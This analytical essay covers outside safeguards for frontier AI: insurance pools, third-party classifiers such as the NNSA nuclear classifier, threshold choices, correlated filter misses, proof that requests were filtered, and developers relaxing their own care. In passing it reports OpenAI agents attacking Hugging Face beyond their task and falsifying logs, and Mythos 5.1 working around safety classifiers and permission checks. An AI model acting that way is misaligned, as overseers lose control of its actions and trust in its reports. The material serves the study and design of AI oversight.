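Nuclear power shows how an industry can insure itself against losses that no single insurer would accept. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy a first layer of liability insurance, currently $500 million per site, from a pool of insurers that share each loss. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond it.

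The pool lets insurers take a larger stake together than any would alone and share the cost of specialist inspectors. Trout notes that nuclear insurers inspect plants and adjust premiums according to an engineering rating. Because operators contribute after an accident, each also has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. The federal nuclear regulator also inspects reactors and can shut them down, so one can't tell from the industry's record how much the insurers improved safety.

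Weil suggests similar contributions from frontier developers. If six developers each had to pay up to $5 billion after a disaster at any one of them, up to $30 billion would be available, 60% of the harm in the earlier example. Each would then have a reason to want the others inspected. Inspections would be harder to arrange than they are for electricity companies, because AI developers are rivals and won't want an inspector to take their training methods to a competitor. The pool would have to employ its own inspectors and keep their detailed findings from its members.

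Trout favours a single specialist insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). It could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. LawAI makes a similar point about fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection too. But the developers would own an AI mutual, and a shared wish to release models quickly could lead them to set weak conditions for themselves. Outside directors and a public regulator with access to the mutual's inspections would reduce that danger. The law would also need to stop developers from leaving for a cheaper insurer whenever the mutual demanded an expensive repair.

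## Classifiers run by someone other than the developer

An outsider who controlled a classifier could prevent harm directly, because a classifier can block a harmful answer before the user sees it. An insurer, by contrast, influences a developer through a contract, usually months before or after any harm. Classifiers are also fairly easy to separate from the model they guard. A business can get one from a different company, run it on its own computers and connect it to almost any model.

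### Where a classifier can sit

A classifier in front of the model can block a question before the model answers, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A classifier behind the model checks the answer itself, so the service must either hold back the text during the check or cut the answer off partway. With agents, the main danger often comes from their actions rather than what they write to the user. A business can therefore put a classifier around the agent to check each proposed action, such as deleting a database, and allow it, block it or ask a human. Developers can also attach small classifiers called probes inside a model to read the numbers it computes as it works.

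Several organisations can divide the work. One might define what counts as harmful, another might train the classifier, and others might decide how strict it should be, run it and act on its results.

### Who sets the threshold

Most classifiers give each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system blocks the text. Suppose a service's classifier scores 100,000 conversations from 0 to 100, and 100 of those conversations are harmful.

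| Threshold | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 70 | 15 | 500 |
| 50 | 5 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 12,000 |

Suppose also that each missed conversation does $1,000 of harm on average and each wrongly blocked one costs the developer $1 in lost business. The total cost is lowest, at $8,000, when the threshold is 50. But if the developer bears only $100 of the harm from each miss, its own costs are lowest at 70, where three times as many harmful conversations get through as at 50. An agency that took the blame for every miss but lost nothing from wrongly blocked use would choose 30 and block 12,000 harmless conversations.

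All three choices use the same classifier, so an outsider who builds a classifier and hands it over controls much less of its effect than whoever sets the threshold. Who builds it still matters for dangers that the training left out, because no sensible threshold will catch a harmful question that the classifier scores at 5.

Anthropic has tightened its own filters in some ways and loosened them in others. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. It also allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Vetted customers can get the same model with looser filters under the name Mythos 5.1.

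Whoever owns the threshold also has to keep checking it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that several filters set to block 1% of one collection of harmless text blocked different shares of other harmless collections. An outside owner would need samples of real traffic to notice such a difference.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a classifier for conversations about making such weapons. Anthropic needed the help because much of the knowledge required to judge whether an answer is dangerous is secret. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been testing Claude models since April 2024, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier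 model in a top-secret environment.

After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and they then turned it into a classifier.

Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

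Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as harmless (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

About 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed made up 3.8% of all prompts. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still raise no false alarms on 80 prompts, and that rate would be a serious problem in real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

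In real use, the classifier raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East made nuclear weapons a common topic, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

The government supplied the knowledge and checked the labels, but Anthropic built the classifier, installed it on its own systems and decided how much traffic it would cover. In August 2025 it was still an experiment covering only part of Claude's traffic. Nothing published suggests that NNSA can read users' conversations, change the threshold or require Anthropic to keep the classifier on. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, but other developers could choose whether to adopt it.

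The partnership also depended on politics. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The following week, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. No public report describes how the review affected the classifier. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would have trouble updating the list of warning signs if the agency stopped helping.

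### Filters run by businesses and vendors

A business that builds a product on someone else's model can have much more control over a filter than NNSA does. Cloud hosts such as Microsoft run filters on the models they sell, and a business can add its own. The Indian insurer in the earlier example could put a classifier in front of its claims assistant, set the threshold and block a question without asking the model's developer.

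Some businesses buy filtering as a service from independent vendors such as Lakera, a Swiss company. Others use their own computers to run open-weight safety models, many of which come from AI developers. Meta publishes Llama Guard, which classifies questions and answers under a safety policy, and OpenAI has released a safety model that applies a policy the user writes. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets a business write its own rules for a chatbot.

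| | Nuclear classifier | Open-weight model run by a business | Vendor's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | NNSA and Anthropic | The AI developer that released it, or the business if it can write the policy | Vendor, with the customer's settings |
| Training | Anthropic | The AI developer that released it | Vendor |
| Threshold | Anthropic | Business | Usually the business |
| Computers | Anthropic's | The business's | Usually the vendor's |
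| Power to block | Anthropic | Business | Business, on the vendor's advice |
| Coverage | Part of Claude's traffic | One business's product | The products of the vendor's customers |

A business that runs an open-weight safety model is unusually independent in operating it, even if a frontier developer trained the model. Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama Guard that a hospital has downloaded, change its threshold or see the text the hospital runs through it. Such models can also work well. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard model of this type reduced the success rate of one kind of attack on an open model from 74% to 3%, but 19% of attacks of a second kind got past it.

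The business still relies on the beliefs of whoever trained the filter. A company that uses Llama Guard to check a Llama model relies on the same developer for both. Choosing a filter from a different developer only partly solves this, because competing companies train on much of the same public data, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out.

A bigger limitation is that a filter covers only the business that uses it. The hospital's filter protects people from the hospital's chatbot, but someone who wants help with a weapon can use the developer's own app or the chatbot of a business with no filter. A business also chooses its threshold with its own customers and lawsuits in mind, and a vendor whose false alarms annoy those customers may lose the contract. An outsider could filter the developer's own app only if the developer agreed or a law required it.

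### What an outside operator cannot see

An outside classifier often receives one piece of text at a time. Without the account's history, its operator can't notice a pattern that builds up over weeks, or clear a false alarm by looking at related conversations as Anthropic did. The developer could reduce this problem by attaching a fixed code number to each account, so that the operator could link requests without learning who made them. A vendor that serves several businesses may also spot the same abuse across them when each business alone sees too little of it to notice.

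Outsiders also can't use probes on a closed model, because they have no access to its internal calculations. The evidence suggests this is a smaller loss than it sounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed attached a probe to an open model, and it blocked none of the prompts that attackers had tailored to it, although it scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. Their tests covered simple probes on older models, so a developer with better probes might gain more.

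An agent's private reasoning may be harder to do without. OpenAI's agents often acknowledged in writing that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but an outside filter might have seen only their commands. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that context helps. In one set of 87 dangerous actions, a DeepSeek model missed five when it saw only the actions, and none when Yang added a human-written description of each. Yang warns that the descriptions often gave away the answer, so the benefit of context is probably smaller than this result suggests. An agent's own account can also be false, as when some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs.

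### Do different filters fail independently?

Researchers describe the overlap between two filters' misses with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same cases. If the filters miss shares p1 and p2 of harmful cases, the share that both miss is

p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

If two filters each miss 10% of the content they should catch, both miss 1% of it when the correlation between their misses (r) is 0, 3.7% when r is 0.3 and about 7.8% when r is 0.75.

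Software engineers learned in the 1980s not to assume that r is zero. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students at two American universities separately wrote programs to the same specification. The researchers ran the programs on a million test cases, and more than one program failed on 1,255 of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that this was far more overlap than independent failures would produce, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

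Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown a year earlier that differences in difficulty alone can cause this. Suppose two filters share no code, staff or data. Half of all harmful requests are easy to recognise, and both filters catch all of them. Each filter independently misses 20% of the other, harder half. Each then misses 10% of all harmful requests, but 2% get past both, twice the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

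Language models seem to have the same problem. In 2025, Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, they make the same mistakes more often, even after allowing for chance. Kim and colleagues found in the same year that when models from different companies both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

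Measurements of filters are newer and harder to interpret. An earlier 2026 study by Alotaibi and three colleagues, which Yang cites, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in all 15 pairs of safeguards it could measure around one model. Alotaibi and Ahmed have since revised that work and now draw a weaker conclusion. Their simulated attackers wrote different prompts for each safeguard, so the correlations showed whether the same harmful goals got past both safeguards, not whether both missed the same text. The correlations therefore shouldn't be used in the formula above.

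They also ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, and successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Much of the apparent overlap may therefore exist because some harmful answers are easier to get from the model than others. The experiment can't establish that a shared weakness causes the overlap, but it also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent.

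In an October 2026 preprint, Yang tested filters on the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a filter should block. One filter consisted of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text. The others were general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Yang asked to judge each action. The table shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions each filter missed.

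| Pair of filters | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 8 and 59 | 1 | 6 |

The two Claude models failed together almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. That rate would result if nearly half of each model's misses had a common cause. Engineers treated a share of half as a stress scenario in the earlier arithmetic. The rules and Claude Opus failed together about as often as independent filters would.

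Using a different company's model hardly helped. GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions, but Opus missed six of those eight. GPT-5.5 missed so few partly because it sent doubtful cases to a human, which Yang counts here as a catch. If nobody reviews those cases, GPT-5.5 misses 55 actions and shares 27 of those misses with Opus, compared with about six expected if the two models' misses were independent. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the other models' about as much as the Claude models' misses did with each other. Counting requests for review as misses, Yang calculates that two language models give as much protection as 1.2 to 1.4 independent filters, and that rules plus one language model give as much as about 1.9 to 2.1.

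Yang therefore advises choosing filters that work by different methods and then testing them together. A vendor's advertised detection rate can mislead a buyer. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule-based filter's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no more of the cases that three language models had all missed.

The result for rules calls for caution. Yang built the rule filter, and Yang's project produced the test actions and patched the rules after seeing some of them. The rules missed 53% of the 87 dangerous actions they weren't designed for. On another team's collection of risky commands, all the filters missed most cases, and the rules' misses were only about halfway between fully overlapping with the language models' misses and being independent of them. Yang's statistical tests did not establish independence, and no attacker was trying to get past the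 filters. The evidence that a second language model adds less than one would expect from its miss rate is stronger than the evidence that simple rules are a reliable remedy.

Each extra filter also adds wrongly blocked requests. After measuring their seven safeguards separately, Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the combined system to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Many of the prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, an outsider who adds a filter should measure how often the whole system, including the developer's filters, wrongly blocks requests.

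### Proof that a request passed through the filter

A developer could promise to send every request through an outsider's classifier and then leave some out, by mistake or on purpose. Changes to a service can easily go unnoticed. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but the service used an older version for 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those, the only sign was a log entry naming the model behind each call.

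A useful record would have to cover the classifier's instructions and threshold as well as its version. Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of tests and 76 in another, although the recorded version was the same. The instructions and the way Yang delivered the tasks had changed.

The most direct approach is to route requests through the outsider's own servers, which pass on only what the classifier allows. The outsider then knows what its servers handled, but not whether the developer has another route to the model. To help detect one, the classifier could issue a receipt for each request, recording the time, the classifier's version and settings, the verdict and a short code computed from the text. Each receipt would carry a digital signature that the developer couldn't forge. An auditor could compare the receipts with billing records. If a developer billed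 customers for 10 million requests but had receipts for only 9.8 million, it would have to explain the other 200,000. Developers don't bill for their own internal use, so checking that would require another count, perhaps from the cloud host's records of computing use.

An easier way for the outsider to check that requests reach its classifier is to open ordinary accounts and send prompts that the classifier reliably blocks. If 1% of requests skip the classifier at random, 300 such tests have a 95% chance of revealing the gap. The tests would probably miss an exemption for one large customer, because the outsider can't use that customer's account. Anthropic's nuclear classifier passed an accidental test of this kind when it flagged prompts from the company's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

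Some chips can also produce signed evidence of which program a machine is running. A developer could use them to host the outsider's classifier in a sealed part of its own computers, where its staff couldn't alter the program. The evidence covers only those machines, so an auditor would still need to know whether other machines were answering requests. A classifier around an agent also needs protection from the agent. In its monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

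### Delay, privacy and cost

A check that takes 0.3 seconds hardly matters to someone asking one question, but running it on every action adds ten minutes to a job in which an agent takes 2,000 actions one after another. The parties must also decide what happens if the outsider's servers fail. Blocking all requests would stop the developer's whole service until the servers recovered, while letting them all through would remove the safeguard for that time.

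Running the classifier may cost less than dealing with what it flags. Suppose it handles 10 million requests a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them. If a person spends two minutes on each of those 50,000 requests, the operator needs more than 200 full-time reviewers. A second model could clear most of the wrongly flagged requests for much less, but if it resembles the classifier, it may repeat the same mistakes.

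Sending every conversation to another company would also create a second place where conversations could be stolen, and some hospitals and law firms would refuse to allow it. Running a sealed classifier on the developer's computers avoids most of this, because the outsider could receive only totals, receipts and perhaps a small sample of flagged text. The outsider would then learn less about the classifier's mistakes. NNSA accepted a strict version of this compromise when it checked only artificial prompts. Those prompts didn't reveal the false alarms that news from the Middle East later caused.

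## Whether developers take less care when outsiders add safeguards

An outside filter protects the public less if the developer responds by neglecting its own. A company that expects someone else to catch most of its mistakes has less reason to spend money preventing them. This is risk compensation, which means taking fewer precautions because another protection has made harm less likely.

Moral hazard also reduces care, but by lowering the developer's cost when harm occurs, as insurance can, rather than by making harm less likely. A misunderstanding can also leave a gap without anyone deciding to take less care, as happened with the internet connection in Irregular's tests. Writing down who is responsible for what can prevent such misunderstandings, but it won't stop a company that knows its duties from choosing to spend less on them.

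### The break-even calculation

Suppose a developer's filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and an outside filter then misses 20% of the requests that reach it. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. If the developer then takes less care and its own filter comes to miss 25%, the total returns to 5%, the same as before the outside filter was added.

The break-even point is the developer's original miss rate divided by the share of its misses that the outside filter also misses. If the two filters tend to miss the same things, that share might be 60%. With an original miss rate of 5%, the break-even point is then 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8.3%.

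| Developer's filter misses | Total if the outside filter misses 20% of those | Total if it misses 60% of those |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

The last column may be too pessimistic. The requests that a neglected filter starts to miss could be fairly easy to detect, so the outside filter would catch most of them. If the outside filter misses 60% of the original 5% but only 20% of the new misses, the developer's miss rate can rise to 15% before the gain disappears.

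Coverage matters as much as shared blind spots. If an outside filter handles only half of the harmful requests and misses 20% of those, 60% of the developer's misses still get through, so break-even is again 8.3%. People harmed through the uncovered half are worse off if the developer takes any less care.

A developer could also keep its filter unchanged and release a more dangerous model. If each missed request now does five times as much harm, a 1% miss rate causes as much harm as a 5% miss rate did before.

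### How far a developer would relax

A developer may not relax its filter as far as the break-even point. Suppose halving the miss rate doubles the cost of the filter, and the developer minimises the sum of that cost and its own share of the harm. If it chose a 5% miss rate when it had the only filter, it would choose 5% / √s after an outsider added a filter that missed a fraction s of what reached it. With s at 20%, the developer relaxes to about 11.2%, and 2.2% of harmful requests get past both filters. Only 1% would have done so if the developer had stayed at 5%, so relaxing loses nearly a third of the possible gain, but the public is still much safer than before.

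The outcome is worse if the developer overestimates the outside filter. Suppose the developer believes the filter misses 20% of the harmful requests that reach it, but it actually misses 60%. The developer still relaxes its own safeguards until they miss 11.2% of harmful requests, but now 6.7% get past both layers, more than when the developer had no outside help.

The cost curve is invented, and a different one could give a worse result even if the developer is well informed. If the filter had a large fixed cost, the developer might drop it entirely, and 20% of harmful requests would get through. With the smoothly rising costs in this example, a developer that spends less on its filter to save money cancels only part of the gain from the outsider's safeguard. More harmful requests get through than before only if the developer also has a false belief about the outsider.

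### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

- **Common failures.** One guard who secretly works for the attackers might defeat the whole force. If each guard has a 1% chance of being such an insider, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance.
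- **Shirking.** Guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks, for example by running more dangerous facilities.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) suggests that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people reviewed the craft, but none noticed that some switches were apparently upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have done better, but the crash can't show that, since nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

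Norman adds a fourth danger, that the most dedicated staff will get around a safeguard that slows their work, as when people prop open a locked door. An outside filter that often blocks harmless requests could tempt a developer's engineers to bypass it.

The size of the shirking effect is the main uncertainty in Sagan's argument. In his illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the force's overall effectiveness under each assumption, if the guards otherwise fail independently.

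| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. But he found no public data on how strong these effects are. He also points out that a larger force can forbid anyone to do a critical job alone, and that one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five.

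In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. With insider infiltration, security fell as managers hired more guards. Shirking alone wasted effort without making security collapse, but it worsened infiltration by forcing managers to hire more people. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but managers kept adding risky facilities until the guards had little spare capacity.

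The finding about shirking follows largely from the numbers Ghaffarzadegan chose. In the simulation, when a site has 20% more guards than it needs, each guard is only 70% effective, so the force's total strength falls to 84% of what the site requires. When the site has twice as many guards as it needs, each is 55% effective, and total strength rises to 110%. Because effectiveness never falls below 55%, managers can always make up for shirking by hiring more guards.

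### Seat belts and compulsory insurance

Road safety has better data. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that compulsory safety devices had not reduced American road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman attributed nearly all of the difference to drivers' behaviour and to the fact that some people would have bought safer cars anyway. His figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died.

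Later researchers mostly found much less compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also looked at changes over time and found some compensation, but the devices' protection far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.

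Seat-belt laws allow a stronger test, because American states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the federal road-safety agency assumed, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. Anderson, Liang and Sabia's *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) extended the data to 1983–2019 and compared states before and after each law, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5% to 9%.

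Belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers took more risks, more of these people would have died. Most estimates by Anderson and colleagues show no such rise. When they gave populous states more weight, however, three of four estimates showed a significant increase after states strengthened an existing belt law. Belted drivers may therefore take somewhat more risk, but the evidence is strongly against Peltzman's nearly complete offset.

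Reckless drivers risk their own lives, whereas an AI developer's mistakes mostly hurt other people, so developers may reduce their care more than drivers do when safeguards are added. People whom an outside filter doesn't cover are like pedestrians, who aren't protected by a car's seat belts, and any study of AI developers should look for harm to them.

Compulsory motor insurance is closer to moral hazard, because it pays for crashes without protecting against them. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied American states from 1970 to 1998. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. They used the laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states, and estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in uninsured drivers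 raised road deaths by about 2%.

If the laws affected deaths only in this way, they should have raised them by roughly 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect directly, some estimates showed an increase and others a decrease, and most were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful once this was illegal. There is a more direct estimate for no-fault laws, which limit when crash victims can sue. These laws raised deaths by about 6%, which suggests that people take less care when they are less likely to pay for the harm they cause.

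### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, which is closer to adding a second filter. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The second nurse therefore reduced errors by about 29%, a small net gain for a whole extra check. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the reduction mattered clinically.

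*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes an Australian hospital that let one nurse check drugs that two nurses had previously checked. Staff reported four errors over seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in the review had not established whether the second check was independent.

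Simulations have shown how a second check can fail. During mock resuscitations of children, a double-check could have caught 29 earlier errors, but all 29 reached the patient (*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*). In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

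Neither simulation shows why the checks were so poor. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists several obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Only that belief resembles risk compensation. The comparisons of error rates count only the errors that remain after both checks, so a small benefit could mean that the first nurse became careless, that the second did, or that both found the same errors hard to see. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record the first nurse's errors before the second nurse saw them.

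### Evidence from AI developers

The AI incidents of 2026 have the same limitation. Anthropic left its classifiers off while it relied on Irregular's isolation, which looks like risk compensation, but Anthropic might have done the same in its own laboratory. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own test, so a developer can be careless even when it has no outsider to rely on.

Documents about a release could provide more direct evidence. If a developer justified a weaker internal filter by pointing to a customer's filter or a government test, this would show it had substituted an outside safeguard for its own. It would not show that the public was worse off, because that depends on how many harmful requests get past the whole system.

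A better study would test the developer's filter with any outside filter switched off, before and after the developer learned that an outsider would add one. It would also need a comparison group, such as similar products that got no outside filter, because filters and attackers both change quickly. The researchers could test a copy of the service with artificial requests to avoid putting real people at risk.

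### When outside scrutiny increases care

Outsiders can also make a developer more careful. Anthropic revised its risk reports while METR was reviewing them, and polluting plants in Gujarat cut their emissions when auditors began to report honestly. Extra protection can make people try harder even when nobody is checking their work. Bunn describes guards at some American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they were outgunned. They would have had a reason to fight if there had been enough guards to win. A safety team that expects its work to fail might try harder if a second layer of safeguards gave it a chance of success.

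Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the outsider does with the developer's mistakes. If an outside filter blocks whatever the developer misses without reporting it, the developer has less reason to be careful. An evaluator who tests the developer's filter by itself and publishes the result exposes carelessness. Such scrutiny is more likely to make the developer more careful if a bad result costs the developer money or delays a launch, and if the developer can't predict what the outsider will examine.

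The same filter can do both jobs if its operator counts the requests it catches. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month. The developer's filter misses 500, and the outside filter catches 400 of those. If the developer's miss rate doubles to 10%, the outside filter will catch 800. A regulator who saw that increase could ask what had changed. More attackers could also have caused it, so the operator should use a fixed set of test requests to confirm that the developer's filter is missing more.

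### Remedies for reduced care

A minimum internal standard would require the developer's filter to meet a limit, such as a 5% miss rate, with all outside layers off. The test has to be large enough to detect a decline. With 100 harmful prompts, a filter at the 5% limit would miss eight or more about one time in eight, so eight misses wouldn't prove that the miss rate had risen to the break-even 8.3%. With 1,000 prompts, a filter at the break-even rate would miss about 83, which a filter at the limit would hardly ever do by chance. However, a developer whose filter missed only 3% might let it slip to 5% once that became the standard.

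Blind tests make it harder for people to take care only when someone is watching. Mock attackers test the guards at each American nuclear plant about once every three years, up from once every eight before September 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. But Bunn notes that the guards know when a test is happening, which is when they are least likely to shirk. He recommends that people independent of the guard force design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk.

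An AI tester could mix artificial harmful requests with ordinary traffic, using accounts the developer can't recognise. The developer would know that tests happen but not which requests are tests. Hiding the outside filter would be harder, because engineers need to know how requests travel through the service, and a secret filter could make faults difficult to trace.

A rule of no release credit would go further by requiring the developer to show that a model was safe enough to release without any outside layer. In the earlier example, the developer would have to keep its miss rate at 5%, and the public would get the full reduction to 1%. Unlike a minimum filter standard, the rule would also address overcompensation, because the developer couldn't use the outside filter to justify a more dangerous model.

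The rule might keep some useful products from ever appearing. A biology model might be safe for vetted laboratories behind a well-run outside filter but not for everyone, and the rule would ignore that protection. Regulators could allow some credit for the outside filter, based on how often both filters miss the same requests in tests. In the cost example, a developer that knew the outside filter missed 60% of what reached it would let its own filter's miss rate rise only to about 6.5%. About 3.9% of harmful requests would then get through both filters, compared with 6.7% when the developer believed the outside filter missed only 20%. Regulators should suspend the credit if the outsider withdraws or either filter changes, until someone has tested the pair again.
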